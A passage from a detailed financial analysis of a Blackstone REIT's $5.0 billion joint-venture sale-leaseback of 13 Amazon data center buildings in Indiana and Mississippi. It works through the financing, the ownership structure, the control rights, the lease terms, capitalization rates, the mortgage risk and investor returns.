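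2. Two subsidiaries of the trust put $1.9 billion of cash into the joint ventures, using the money from the May share sale.
3. Companies that belong entirely to the joint ventures borrow about $2.5 billion, with the buildings as security.
4. The joint ventures use the trust's cash and the borrowed money to pay Amazon's side.
5. The owners sign an operating agreement for each joint venture, which gives the trust's side 75.1% and Amazon's side 24.9%.
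6. The leases on all 13 buildings begin, and Amazon.com, Inc. guarantees the rent.

The numbered steps depend on one another, so they are less sequential than the list suggests. Lenders won't advance money on buildings the borrower doesn't own yet, Amazon won't give up the buildings until it is sure of its money, and the joint ventures can't pay Amazon until the lenders have paid them. Parties to large property deals normally solve this by leaving the signed documents and the money with an escrow agent, often a title insurance company, which releases everything at once. If a document or payment is missing on closing day, Amazon keeps the buildings and the trust keeps its cash.

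Amazon could have reached the same position by selling all the buildings and buying back a 25% stake, but a contribution is simpler because Amazon never has to sell the share it wants to keep. A contribution does not necessarily save tax, because US rules generally treat cash that an owner receives soon after putting property into a partnership as proceeds of a sale, with an exception for some of the money the partnership has borrowed.

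### Where the $5.0 billion comes from

Only part of the $5.0 billion is cash:

| Source | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The trust's contribution | $1.9 billion | Cash |
| New mortgages | $2.5 billion | Cash |
| Amazon's remaining stake | $0.6 billion | Value left in the buildings |
| Total | $5.0 billion | |

The two owners' amounts are 75.1% and 24.9% of the $2.5 billion left after the mortgages ($1.88 billion and $0.62 billion before rounding).

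Amazon's side can therefore receive up to about $4.4 billion, less transaction costs. That is 88% of the gross value, although Amazon is giving up only 75.1% of the ownership. The difference is borrowed money:

75.1% of $5.0 billion = $3.76 billion, for the share Amazon gives up

24.9% of $2.5 billion = $0.62 billion, borrowed against the share Amazon keeps

$3.76 billion + $0.62 billion = $4.38 billion

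Amazon is selling most of the property and, in effect, taking out a mortgage on the rest. The joint ventures' subsidiaries owe that debt, and Amazon's share of future income will be smaller because the lenders are paid first.

Transaction costs, such as legal fees, title insurance and lenders' charges, reduce the payment. Their size is not public, but the $5.0 billion gross value includes them, according to secwatch.observer. If they came to $50 million, or 1% of that value, and the joint ventures paid them, the buildings would be worth $4.95 billion. Amazon would receive about $4.33 billion in cash and hold a 24.9% stake worth $0.61 billion, which together would be about $12 million less than the buildings' value. Amazon would therefore bear about a quarter of the costs and the trust the rest, unless the contract assigns particular bills to one side.

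After the contribution, the trust would still have about $50 million from its share sale, the interest it has earned since May, and the $1 billion credit line, which was unused at the end of June.

### Who will own what

Each campus will have its own set of companies. The table matches them to the campuses by the state abbreviations in their names:

| Role | Indiana campus | Mississippi campus |
|---|---|---|
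| Trust's subsidiary, with 75.1% | Jade IN Member LLC | Jade MS Member LLC |
| Amazon's affiliate, with 24.9% | Jade SMIN LLC | Jade SMMS LLC |
| Joint venture | First limited liability company | Second limited liability company |
| Borrower | Subsidiary of the first joint venture | Subsidiary of the second joint venture |
| Tenant | Amazon Data Services, Inc. | Amazon Data Services, Inc. |
| Guarantor of the rent | Amazon.com, Inc. | Amazon.com, Inc. |

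The borrowers will probably also hold title to the buildings, since the buildings secure the loans. At least four companies would then separate the trust's shareholders from the property. The shareholders own shares in the trust, which owns Jade IN Member, which owns most of a joint venture, which owns the company with the buildings. A fifth company is probably near the top. A draft management agreement from Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust names BXDC Operating Partnership LP, and REITs commonly hold all their property through such a partnership, partly because a seller can accept partnership units instead of cash and put off paying tax. Amazon is keeping its stake in the joint ventures themselves.

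The layers are mostly there to limit liability. Someone who sues one joint venture should not be able to reach the other's assets or the trust's remaining assets. The non-recourse mortgages rely on the same separation, because the lenders can generally claim the buildings but cannot pursue the owners for any shortfall.

### What control means here

A subsidiary of Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust will be the managing member of each joint venture and run its "business and affairs", according to the trust. Owning 75.1% would not by itself give the trust control, because the owners of a limited liability company can divide authority as they like in the operating agreement. The trust has hired BX REIT Advisors to run the trust itself, so in practice Blackstone's staff will manage the joint ventures.

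Amazon's side will have to approve some decisions. The trust divided these into "major decisions" and "fundamental decisions" in its filing but did not list them. In other property joint ventures, a minority owner typically must approve selling a building, taking on new debt, admitting another owner, changing the operating agreement and filing for bankruptcy. When a contract has two lists, the minority owner often loses its say on the longer one if its stake falls below a set size, but keeps its say on the most basic matters. The lists for the AWS buildings are probably similar, though that is a guess from common practice.

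If it is right, the trust has less control than it seems to. A landlord with one tenant and a triple-net lease has few everyday decisions. It collects the rent, pays the lenders and distributes what is left. The decisions that could make or lose serious money come up rarely: when to refinance the mortgages, whether to sell a campus, and what to do with a building if Amazon leaves. Minority owners usually have a veto over at least the first two.

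Control over distributions matters more to the trust than to most investors. A REIT in a partnership must count its share of the partnership's taxable income as its own, even in a year when the partnership distributes nothing. If Amazon could delay distributions from the joint ventures, the trust might have to pay dividends on income it had not received.

Amazon will also be on both sides of the leases, as tenant and co-owner. The joint ventures should earn about $350 million in the first year, before interest, and Amazon's 24.9% share of that is $87 million. Amazon would still gain from lower rent. A cut of $10 million a year would save it $10 million as tenant and lose it about $2.5 million as owner, leaving it about $7.5 million better off at the trust's expense. Joint venture agreements therefore commonly exclude an owner from the venture's decisions about a lease with that owner's own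 affiliate. Without such a rule, Amazon might be able to stop the joint ventures from enforcing the leases against it.

The two sides attached a draft of the operating agreement to the contract in November, and the version they sign at the closing must be substantially the same, so they should have little left to negotiate.

### Selling a stake or buying out the other owner

Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust disclosed that the operating agreement will restrict how each side can transfer its stake. Its summary leaves out how long each owner must wait before selling and whether either has a right to buy the other out.

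Amazon would not want Microsoft or Google as its landlord. A rival that owned the buildings would learn Amazon's lease terms and have a say in renewals, even if a triple-net lease kept it out of the server halls. Agreements with large tenants commonly ban sales to competitors, and Amazon had the bargaining power to get such a ban. The trust has reason to want Amazon to keep its stake for some years, because a tenant that owns part of a building loses a little more by letting it decline.

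Despite these restrictions, the trust's shareholders can sell their shares on any trading day, though the trust itself may have to keep its stake in the joint ventures.

Property partners use several kinds of buyout clause. The mildest is a right of first offer, which requires an owner who wants to sell to give the other owner the first chance to buy. A buy-sell clause is much harsher. One owner names a value for the whole venture, and the other must either sell its stake or buy out the first owner at that value. The risk of having to buy is meant to keep the named value fair.

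With these two owners, a buy-sell clause would favor Amazon. Suppose Amazon named a value of $5.0 billion for the buildings while the joint ventures still owed $2.5 billion. The trust would have to sell its stake for $1.88 billion or pay $0.62 billion for Amazon's. It spent nearly all its cash on this deal, so it would need to borrow the money or sell new shares, possibly at a poor price. Amazon could therefore name a value somewhat below what the buildings were worth and expect the trust to sell. The trust would have been unwise to accept such a clause without a long delay before either owner could use it.

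Amazon might have preferred an option to buy the buildings back at a fixed price, which would let it take any gain in their value and leave the trust with any loss. But such an option would probably prevent Amazon from accounting for the transfer as a sale, so Amazon is less likely to have one.

### What could stop the closing

The deal depends on Amazon's side receiving a minimum amount of cash at closing. The contract sets the amount and allows certain adjustments, but the trust's summary omits the figure. The minimum presumably protects Amazon from handing over the buildings for less than it planned to raise.

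The minimum payment to Amazon would matter most if the lenders provided less than expected. If the mortgages came to $2.2 billion instead of $2.5 billion, the owners' equity would be $2.8 billion, and the trust's 75.1% would cost it $2.10 billion, about $225 million more than planned. Even if the trust drew that sum from its credit line, Amazon would receive $4.30 billion instead of $4.38 billion, because more of its money would stay in the buildings. That $75 million shortfall would breach the minimum only if the two sides had set it less than $75 million below the expected payment.

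The lenders' written commitments make a shortfall of that size unlikely. The contract has other closing conditions that the trust did not describe in its summary. In property deals these usually include clear title to the land, no serious damage to the buildings and no court order against the transfer.

The deal does not end automatically if the December 31 deadline passes. Unless one side uses its right to terminate, the two could still close in January.

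Whether anyone owes the $150 million fee depends on why the closing is late:

| What happens | Who may terminate | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| A condition is still unmet at the deadline, through neither side's fault | Either side | None |
| The trust's side is required to close and does not | Amazon's side | $150 million to Amazon's side |
| Amazon's side is required to close and does not | The trust's side | $150 million to the trust's side |
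| The contract's terms extend the deadline | Neither side on the ground of lateness, until the new date | None |

The fee can also fall due before the deadline. If every condition were met in mid-December and the trust failed to pay on the closing date, Amazon could terminate the agreement and claim the $150 million before the end of the year.

Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust warned its shareholders that it might have to pay a termination fee if the deal fell through. If the trust was ready to put in its $1.9 billion but the banks withheld the mortgages, it might still owe the fee unless the contract makes the loans a condition of its duty to close. The trust's side arranged the loans, so Amazon would have had a good argument that the trust should bear that risk.

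The fee would be a heavy expense for the trust, though a minor one for a company of Amazon's size. It equals about $1.49 a share, or nearly 10% of the closing price on November 27, and is more than six times the trust's net income for its first two quarters.

The fee is the most that either side can lose to the other by backing out, so it determines how far the buildings' value must move before breaking the contract makes financial sense. If another investor offered Amazon the same structure at a gross value of $5.2 billion, Amazon would receive about $150 million more for the 75.1% share, just enough to cover the fee. With the same rent, that corresponds to a capitalization rate of 6.7% instead of 7.0%. If the buildings' value fell to $4.8 billion before the closing, a rate of 7.3%, the trust would lose as much by completing the purchase as by paying the fee to withdraw.

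Property values can move that far in a few months, though seldom in the seven weeks between the signing and the deadline. Both sides would also have to consider the drawbacks of starting again. The trust would be holding cash again, its one-year tax allowance for income from that cash would run out in May 2027, and it would have hurt its reputation with the kind of seller it most wants to attract. According to secwatch.observer, the trust told investors that sale-leasebacks with hyperscalers double the size of the market in which it can buy.

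## The lease Amazon will sign

At the closing, Amazon Data Services will lease back all the buildings on both campuses and keep using them as before. The leases will run for an average of 12 years, and renewals could extend that average to 32 years. The rent will rise 2.75% a year, and Amazon Data Services' parent, Amazon.com, Inc., will guarantee the payments.

For detailed lease terms, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust referred its shareholders to a model lease, the "Form of Data Center Lease Agreement", which it had filed with the registration statement for its share offering. The trust said the final leases would be "materially consistent" with this model and with the purchase criteria in its prospectus, which allows some differences. The trust filed the model before it had found anything to buy, and Amazon is a large enough tenant to insist on changes.

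### Twelve years of rent

The first year's rent should be close to $350 million, the net operating income implied by the 7.0% capitalization rate. If the rent rises on each anniversary of the closing, then

rent in year *n* = $350 million × 1.0275ⁿ⁻¹

and the total for 12 years is

$350 million × (1.0275¹² − 1) ÷ 0.0275 = about $4.9 billion

| Year | Rent for the year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
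| 1 | $350 million | $0.35 billion |
| 3 | $370 million | $1.08 billion |
| 6 | $401 million | $2.25 billion |
| 9 | $435 million | $3.52 billion |
| 12 | $472 million | $4.90 billion |

The trust rounded both the price and the rate, so the first year's rent could be from about $344 million to $356 million. The rent would be slightly higher than net operating income if the owners had to pay some of the running costs.

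Twelve years of rent comes to slightly less than the buildings' $5.0 billion value, even before the joint ventures pay any interest. The owners therefore need the buildings to be worth something when the leases end.

The 12-year lease term is an average, and differences between the individual leases would affect the rent due in later years more than the total. If leases with half the rent ran for 10 years and the rest for 14, Amazon would still owe about $4.9 billion in total, but it would owe only $236 million in year 12, and the owners would have to start looking for new tenants two years sooner.

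A fixed annual increase of 2.75% protects the owners from falling rents but leaves them exposed to inflation. If prices rise 2% a year, the rent in year 12 will buy about 8% more than the rent in year 1. At 4% inflation, it will buy about 12% less.

The owners also give up any extra income if market rents grow faster than Amazon's rent. Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's *Company Presentation* (August 2026) puts US rent growth at 22% a year, a figure based partly on recent leases at QTS, a developer Blackstone owns. That pace is unlikely to last another 12 years. But if the market rent for the AWS buildings grew by even 5% a year, it would reach about $599 million in year 12, $127 million more than Amazon would be paying.

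The joint ventures' accounts will probably show a steadier income than the table does. US accounting rules generally require a landlord to spread fixed rent increases evenly over the lease, so the joint ventures would report about $408 million every year. That would be $58 million more than they collect in the first year and $64 million less than they collect in the last. For shareholders, the cash collected is the better measure of whether the rent covers the interest and dividends.

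### Twenty more years, if Amazon wants them

Amazon will have two 10-year renewal options, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the trust's third-quarter filing. That fits the averages in the other filing, which are 12 years for the initial term and 32 years with renewals. If the deal closes on schedule, the average initial term will end around December 2038 and the last renewal around December 2058.

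The renewal options belong to Amazon, so it can keep the buildings if it likes the terms, but the owners cannot make it stay. If Amazon renewed every lease and the rent kept rising by 2.75% a year, the total rent over 32 years would be about $17.6 billion. Amazon is committing to only $4.9 billion of that, or 28%.

The trust did not disclose in its November filing how the two sides will set the rent for a renewal. The usual methods are to continue the fixed increases or to reset the rent to the market level. Continuing the increases would favor Amazon. The rent in year 13 would be about $485 million. If similar buildings then rented for $600 million, Amazon would renew and save $115 million a year. If they rented for $400 million, Amazon could threaten to leave unless the owners cut the rent to around that level.

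Resetting the rent to the market level would let the owners collect more if market rents had risen. Some leases also set a floor, often the previous year's rent, so the rent cannot fall at renewal. But a floor doesn't help the owners if the tenant doesn't renew.

The trust referred to "leases" without saying how many there would be, so it is unclear whether Amazon could renew building by building. If each of the 13 buildings has its own lease, Amazon could keep the best ones in Indiana and hand back the four in Mississippi. Amazon would have to keep or give up a whole campus if there is one lease for each, which would make it harder to leave the owners with only the least wanted buildings.

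Amazon will have practical reasons to stay. It will have expensive equipment in the buildings, and moving a working data center is difficult. It would also need to find other space, and CoStar News reports that AI demand has pushed US data center vacancies to historic lows and that power is the tightest constraint on new supply. But that shortage may not last until 2038, and by then buildings designed for the computers of 2026 may suit Amazon less well.

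### What Amazon.com guarantees

The guarantee covers the "payment obligations" of Amazon Data Services. If the subsidiary misses the rent, the joint ventures can demand it from Amazon.com. They can probably also demand other sums due under the leases, such as property tax they have paid and billed to the subsidiary.

A tenant's promise to do something, such as mend a roof, is not in itself a payment obligation. But leases usually let the landlord do neglected work and charge the tenant for it, and the guarantee would then cover that charge. The main difference is therefore a delay, provided the owners notice the neglect.

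The trust did better on this lease than its own standards required. It warned in its August presentation that the tenant or guarantor would sometimes be only a "creditworthy, significant subsidiary" of a hyperscaler's parent. Amazon Data Services is a significant subsidiary of Amazon, so its signature alone might have met the trust's criteria.

The parent's signature would matter most if the subsidiary went bankrupt. US bankruptcy law allows a bankrupt tenant to abandon a lease, and limits the landlord's claim for lost future rent to one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years' rent. With 12 years left, the limit would be 1.8 years' rent, or about $640 million of the $4.9 billion. A solvent guarantor generally cannot use this limit, so the joint ventures could pursue Amazon.com for the rest, less whatever they earned from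 new tenants.

Lenders care about the guarantee for the same reason. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that a rating of a bond backed by a data center is "in substance" a rating of the lease. The AWS buildings will have mortgages rather than bonds, but their lenders also depend on the rent, and a guarantee from a company rated AA makes them much surer of getting it.

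A company that issues a bond must repay the principal at the end, but Amazon only has to return the buildings when its 12-year leases end. The guarantee does not oblige Amazon to renew, find another tenant or make up a fall in the buildings' value.

### Who pays the running costs

Triple-net leases vary more than the name suggests. The trust described its target leases in August as "primarily" triple-net, and added in an endnote that some tenants might reimburse most operating expenses but not all. For the AWS buildings it used the term without that qualification. The usual division in a triple-net lease of a whole powered shell would be:

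| Cost | Usual payer | What may stay with the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax | Amazon | Nothing while Amazon is the tenant |
| Insurance on the building | Amazon | Any extra coverage the owners want |
| Routine repairs | Amazon | Nothing |
| Replacing the roof or structure | Varies | All, part or none of the cost |
| Servers, cooling and electrical equipment | Amazon, as their owner | Nothing |
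| Electricity | Amazon | Nothing |
| Interest, accounting and management fees | The owners | All of it |

Amazon pays any increase in property tax. The sale could lead to a higher assessment because it sets a price for buildings that had never been sold.

Insurance is less simple because very large companies often prefer to insure themselves, paying for losses out of their own funds. If the leases allow this, the owners would depend on Amazon instead of an insurer to pay for a burned building. That risk is small at Amazon's current credit rating, but the owners would want the right to demand ordinary insurance if the rating fell.

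Major replacements are the cost most likely to fall on the owners. Under the strictest triple-net leases, the tenant replaces everything, including the roof and structure, while the landlord remains responsible for those two under milder ones. Because a tenant has little reason to buy a new roof shortly before it leaves, many leases split the cost by how much of the roof's expected life falls within the lease. If a $5 million roof should last 20 years and Amazon installs it with two years left on the lease, Amazon might pay $500,000 and the owners $4.5 million. Morgan Lewis notes that landlords and tenants may agree on credits or reimbursements for capital spending, depending on the length of the lease.

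Since the buildings are new, most of these bills should come after the first 12 years. The owners also avoid replacing the chillers, batteries and switchgear, the largest replacements in a typical data center. A landlord that supplied this equipment would expect to replace much of it within 20 years.

The owners still bear some of these costs. A tenant that expects to pay for repairs will offer less rent, as Morgan Lewis also points out. When Amazon leaves, the owners become responsible for the property tax, insurance and upkeep of an empty building.

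### When something goes wrong

The running costs are fairly predictable. The clauses on damage, outages and early departure cover rarer events. For these, the exact wording of the model lease and the final leases will matter more than common practice, though common practice still shows how much money could depend on each clause.

If a fire destroyed one of the buildings, Amazon would lose its servers under any lease, but the terms would determine whether the owners lost rent. The average building should bring in about $27 million of rent in the first year, so the owners would lose about $40 million if the lease suspended rent during an 18-month rebuild. Under the strictest leases, the tenant must rebuild and keep paying rent. More commonly, the rent stops for the part of the building the tenant can't use, and insurance replaces it for about a year. Many leases also let the tenant leave if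 rebuilding would take too long or if the fire happens near the end of the term. The owners might then receive enough insurance money for a new building but have no tenant for it.

Amazon bears most of the risk of power failures. In a turnkey data center, the landlord often promises to keep the power and cooling systems working almost all the time and reduces the rent when they fail. The landlord of a powered shell has no such systems to run and normally makes no such promise. Morgan Lewis still recommends detailed provisions on interruptions, because data centers cannot tolerate them. Amazon would expect to pay rent through a failure of the grid or its own switchgear, but perhaps not through one caused by the joint ventures neglecting a substation they owned. A rent reduction would help Amazon little, since the rent on an average building is only about $3,000 an hour.

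An early termination right would be much more serious for the owners than a fire. Hyperscale leases often last 15 to 20 years, but tenants increasingly ask for the right to end them early, according to DLA Piper's *Navigating hyperscale lease terms and termination rights* (2025). In several cases in 2025, tenants used such rights or withdrew from large commitments, leaving developers with empty buildings. If Amazon could leave the AWS buildings after year 7, about $2.2 billion of the $4.9 billion would no longer be certain, before counting any termination fee.

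There are good reasons to doubt that Amazon has a broad right to end the lease early. Such clauses often protect tenants from construction delays, and these buildings are finished. Lenders would also be reluctant to provide $2.5 billion if the tenant could leave after a few years. The trust mentioned no early exit in its filing, and calling the term 12 years would be misleading if Amazon could easily leave sooner. Narrower rights, such as leaving after a major fire, are much more likely.

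Amazon may want to bring in another company before the leases end. It could sublease the building, remaining the tenant and collecting rent from that company, or assign the lease, making that company the tenant. Landlords usually allow transfers within the tenant's group but want to approve outsiders. The main danger for the owners is an assignment that releases the guarantee, because they would then rely on another company's credit instead of Amazon's. If the guarantee continues, they have less reason to care who uses the building. Renting computing power to AWS customers would normally count as neither a sublease nor an assignment.

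Large tenants often ask for a right to buy as well. The most common form is a right of first refusal, which would allow Amazon to match any outside offer for a building. The owners would get the same price from either buyer, but fewer outsiders may bid, because they have less reason to spend months and large legal fees on an offer that Amazon can take over at the last moment.

When Amazon leaves, the lease's clause on the condition of the buildings will matter. A landlord usually gets back a clean, sound building, with allowance for ordinary wear. For a powered shell, the lease also needs to specify whether Amazon must remove its cooling and electrical systems, may remove them, or must leave them behind. The gap between the AWS price and the trust's prospectus assumption is about $7.3 million per megawatt. If that is what the systems cost, putting new ones into all 13 buildings would take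 about $4.7 billion, nearly the value of the buildings. Another hyperscaler might prefer to install its own, as Amazon did. A smaller tenant would probably expect the owners to pay, and Amazon's 12-year-old systems would help only if they suited the new tenant's computers.

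## The price, the mortgages and the buyer's return

The 7.0% capitalization rate is based only on the first year, when the buildings should earn about $350 million. If two buildings both sold at 7.0%, one with a flat rent and the other with a rent that rises 2.75% a year, the second would earn 35% more by year 12. The trust's return could depend most on the buildings' value when Amazon's leases end, but nobody knows that value yet, so investors compare deals by their first-year rates.

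### Why the rate is higher than in similar sales

On its August call, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust said that close to $30 billion of recent comparable sales had capitalization rates in the low to mid 6% range, but it didn't list the sales. Digital Realty's purchase from Blackstone funds in June had an expected capitalization rate of just over 6.5%. KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency, rated bonds backed by a mortgage on a data center in New Albany, Ohio, which one hyperscaler rents until 2045. KBRA's figures imply an appraised value of about $1.6 billion and a yearly net cash flow of about $104 million, or 6.5% of that value.

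At 6.5%, Amazon's $350 million of rent would have cost $5.38 billion instead of $5.0 billion, and at 6.25%, $5.6 billion. The trust is therefore paying roughly 7% to 11% less per dollar of first-year rent than these other buyers.

Rent increases can account for the whole gap with the Virginia buildings. Auchincloss, in *Digital Realty Agrees to Buy Blackstone’s Stake*, reports that the tenants there signed for 15 years with yearly increases of 3.6%, compared with 12 years and 2.75% for Amazon. If rent keeps growing at a fixed rate and the property always sells at the same capitalization rate, the yearly return before debt is simply the two rates added together:

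AWS portfolio: 7.0% + 2.75% = 9.75%

Virginia buildings: 6.5% + 3.6% = 10.1%

By that measure, Digital Realty got the better price. The measure is crude, since no lease lasts forever. Over the first 12 years, rent from the AWS buildings adds up to 98% of their gross value, slightly more than the 95% in Virginia. But Virginia's annual rent per dollar of value catches up in year 10, and its leases run three years longer than Amazon's.

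Digital Realty also had to wait for its three buildings to "stabilize", meaning to be finished and earning full rent. Two were due to stabilize in the first half of 2027 and the third in 2028. The company also took on the remaining construction costs. A buyer should want some extra return for the delay and those costs. In the Blackstone deal, Amazon starts paying rent at the closing. Digital Realty's price may also differ from what an outsider would pay in cash, because the company was already a partner in the project and paid about two thirds of the $3.5 billion in its own shares.

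Location should push the AWS rate up. 金融界 describes both sites as emerging locations that compete for projects by offering land, power and incentives, and expects fewer buyers if the trust sells. In August an analyst asked Pell whether the trust would go beyond the top markets to do sale-leasebacks with hyperscalers. Pell answered that it was focused on the criteria it had set out, but three months later it agreed to buy in Mississippi. The 7.0% is also an average for two different places. If each building earns the same rent and the Indiana campus is priced at 6.5%, the Mississippi campus must be priced at about 8.5%.

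The effect of the shells on the rate is less clear. In a turnkey building, part of the rent pays for chillers and batteries that the landlord will have to replace, so a dollar of shell rent is worth more to an owner than a dollar of turnkey rent. This is a reason for a lower rate on shells. But when the tenant leaves and takes its equipment, a shell earns nothing until somebody installs more, which is a reason for a higher rate.

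The sale-leaseback could have raised the rate, because Amazon negotiated its rent and its price together. Suppose other tenants would pay only $320 million a year to rent these buildings. At that rent, the $5.0 billion price gives a rate of 6.4%, and the other $30 million a year is Amazon paying back part of a generous price. That extra rent would stop when the leases ended. It's hard to know whether the $350 million is above the market rent without figures for comparable shells in northern Indiana and Mississippi.

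The trust may have had little competition. In late 2025, CRE Daily's *Data Centers Drive $3.5B Blackstone CMBS Refinance Deal* described big institutional buyers for fully leased data centers as scarce, and few of them could buy $5.0 billion of buildings at once. That scarcity helps the trust now but would hurt it later if buyers were still scarce when it sold.

The 7.0% rate doesn't seem to be enough evidence for 金融界's conclusion that large investors will pay for scarce power but refuse to pay extra for an endless AI boom. Slower rent growth and weaker locations would justify a higher rate even if every investor expected the boom to continue.

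### Who is lending the $2.5 billion

Mortgages from the joint ventures' lenders will cover the shortfall of almost $2 billion that 金融界 calculated for the trust. 金融界 compared 75.1% of the full $5.0 billion with the $1.75 billion the trust first raised, without counting the mortgages.

Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust did not disclose the lenders, interest rate or maturity in its summary of the contract. As of December 6, 2026, no press report had given these details, and no agency had published a rating of the debt. Dina lists Morgan Stanley, CBRE Capital Markets, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo as financial advisers, but they are not necessarily lenders.

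The first details came on December 2, in 金融界's *传黑石拟发7.2亿美元CMBS 为收购亚马逊(AMZN.US)承租数据中心融资* (2026). The trust reportedly plans to raise about $720 million for the purchase by selling commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), with Morgan Stanley arranging the sale. The plan is at an early stage and the terms could change.

To create such securities, a bank makes an ordinary mortgage loan and transfers it to a separate trust, which sells bonds to investors. The borrower's interest payments then go to the bondholders in a fixed order. Bondholders who accept a lower interest rate are repaid first, and those who are repaid last take the first losses. The borrower now owes the money to hundreds of investors through an administrator, which can make the terms harder to renegotiate.

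The $720 million in bonds is 29% of the planned borrowing, and four of the 13 buildings, or 31%, are in Mississippi. The bonds could therefore cover the whole Mississippi mortgage, with other lenders keeping the Indiana one. This is a guess based only on those percentages, and the banks might instead sell part of each loan.

### What the lenders can claim

Because the mortgages are non-recourse, the lenders' main remedy after a default is to take the buildings and sell them. Such loans usually make exceptions for fraud and similar misconduct by the owners. Lenders can normally also claim the rent after a default, so Amazon would pay them instead of the joint venture, and Amazon.com's guarantee would cover those payments too.

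If both loans defaulted with the full $2.5 billion outstanding, the proceeds of selling the buildings, after costs, would go to:

| Sale proceeds | Lenders | The trust | Amazon as co-owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.88 billion | $0.62 billion |
| $3.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.75 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

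If the value fell by 30%, the trust would lose 60% of its investment. If it fell below $2.5 billion, the lenders would bear any further losses.

Because the lenders' claims are limited, the owners could give up a campus that is worth less than its loan. If the Mississippi loan is $720 million and the value of the four buildings falls to $500 million, for example, the owners could hand the buildings to the lenders and keep the Indiana campus, provided the two loans are separate. If each loan is also secured on the other campus, giving up the Mississippi buildings would put the Indiana campus at risk. The trust did not explain in the filing's summary which arrangement applies.

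The joint ventures are unlikely to miss an interest payment while Amazon pays its rent. At an assumed interest rate of 5.5%, they would owe $137.5 million a year in interest and earn $350 million in the first year. The rate would have to reach 14% for interest to take all of that income. A default is more likely when the loans fall due and the joint ventures have to repay $2.5 billion at once.

### Replacing the loans

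Loans on data centers like these often require only interest payments for years, so the borrower still owes the full amount at the end and must refinance or sell the building. The KBRA-rated Ohio loan has a fixed rate and requires only interest for 10 years. If the borrower has not repaid it by then, the cash left after interest goes to repaying the bondholders instead of to the owners. Any remaining balance is due after 20 years.

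That schedule would fit Amazon's leases poorly. If the AWS mortgages began in December 2026 on the same terms, the 10 years would end in December 2036, with two years left on the average lease. If the joint ventures used all the rent left after paying 5.5% interest, they could repay about $0.67 billion in those two years. They would still owe $1.83 billion on buildings that Amazon could then leave. The Ohio lease runs for about nine years after the same date, so its lenders can recover far more from the rent.

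A shorter loan would bring the problem forward. CREFC's *CRE Securitized Debt Update* (2025), a trade association's newsletter, describes a $1.5 billion floating-rate loan to QTS in July 2025 on two new single-tenant data centers in Georgia and Virginia. Its initial term was two years, with options to extend it to seven. A similar loan on the AWS buildings would first fall due in 2028, when Amazon would still owe 10 years of rent. The joint ventures could probably refinance it easily, but only at the interest rates of the time. 金融界 calls this a main risk of the deal, since Amazon's fixed 2.75% rent increases may not keep up with the cost of new loans.

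Lenders have been eager so far. In February 2026, Blackstone's infrastructure fund replaced the debt on three QTS data centers with a $2.05 billion loan and took out $419 million in cash, according to CoStar News' *Blackstone secures $2 billion data center CMBS loan* (2026). But the debt markets had a rougher spell before the August call, when a Wells Fargo analyst pointed out that investors had been placing fewer orders than usual for some large financings. Pell thought it was too early to see an effect on building prices and suggested that unsettled markets might bring the trust more sellers.

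金融界 expects the coming bonds to test investor demand, because Blue Owl, another investment firm, is marketing $400 million of debt on a Northern Virginia data center that Amazon also rents. If investors insist on high interest rates for both, that would be an early warning that refinancing the AWS buildings could be expensive, even with Amazon paying the rent.

At half the gross value, the AWS mortgages look moderate compared with other loans. The Ohio borrower owes about 78% of the appraised value. KBRA assumed 18.9% less cash flow than the bond's issuer did and valued the building 27.2% below the appraisal, so the loan exceeds KBRA's valuation. The same 27.2% cut would put the AWS buildings at $3.64 billion, still well above their mortgages. The Ohio loan may cover a larger share of the value partly because the tenant has a 20-year lease, which lets a lender depend less on the building.

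Blackstone borrowed much less per megawatt against ten older Northern Virginia data centers, all occupied by AWS. CommercialSearch's *Blackstone Lands $550M for Data Center Portfolio* reports that it borrowed $550 million against 376 megawatts of capacity, or about $1.5 million per megawatt, compared with $3.9 million for the new AWS mortgages. The older buildings date from 2013 to 2019 and may have much lower rents, and Blackstone may not have asked for the largest possible loan. Still, if lenders in the late 2030s offered only $1.5 million per megawatt on the Indiana and Mississippi buildings, the joint ventures could borrow about $0.95 billion, which is $1.55 billion less than they would owe.

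The trust has its own reason to want less debt. It told investors in August that it would aim to borrow 40% of the value of its assets over time, and this purchase starts it at 50%. To get down to 40% at today's values, it would have to either sell new shares to buy about $0.94 billion of property without borrowing, or use cash to pay down the loans.

### The first year's cash

With an interest rate of 5.5%, the trust's first-year return before fees is:

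$2.5 billion × 5.5% = $137.5 million of interest

$350 million − $137.5 million = $212.5 million for the two owners

75.1% × $212.5 million = $160 million for the trust

$160 million ÷ $1.9 billion = 8.4%

The 5.5% is an assumption, and each percentage point of interest changes the result by about one point:

| Interest rate | Yearly interest | Trust's share of the rest | Return on $1.9 billion |
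|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | $112.5 million | $178 million | 9.4% |
| 5.5% | $137.5 million | $160 million | 8.4% |
| 6.5% | $162.5 million | $141 million | 7.4% |
| 7.0% | $175 million | $131 million | 6.9% |
| 8.0% | $200 million | $113 million | 5.9% |

If the owners paid for everything in cash, the trust would earn 7.0%. Borrowing raises that return only if the interest rate is below 7.0%. At 7.0%, the joint ventures would pay lenders all of the $175 million a year earned on the half of the purchase financed with loans, so borrowing would add nothing. (The table shows 6.9% because the trust's contribution is $1.88 billion before rounding.) At 8.0%, interest would exceed the earnings on that half by $25 million a year, and the owners would bear the difference.

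Returns should improve in later years if the interest rate is fixed. The first rent increase, of 2.75%, adds about $9.6 million, which all goes to the owners and raises their cash by 4.5%. By year 12 the trust's share would be about $251 million, or 13% of what it invested. If the rate is floating, a rise of less than half a percentage point would cancel the first year's gain.

Shareholders will not receive the full 8.4%. The base management fee would be about $15 million at the late-November share price, which would reduce the return to 7.6% before the trust's other expenses. That leaves about $1.43 a share, or 7.2% for someone who paid $20 in the offering. An investor who bought at the market price of $15.33 would earn 9.3%.

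### How much depends on the buildings' final value

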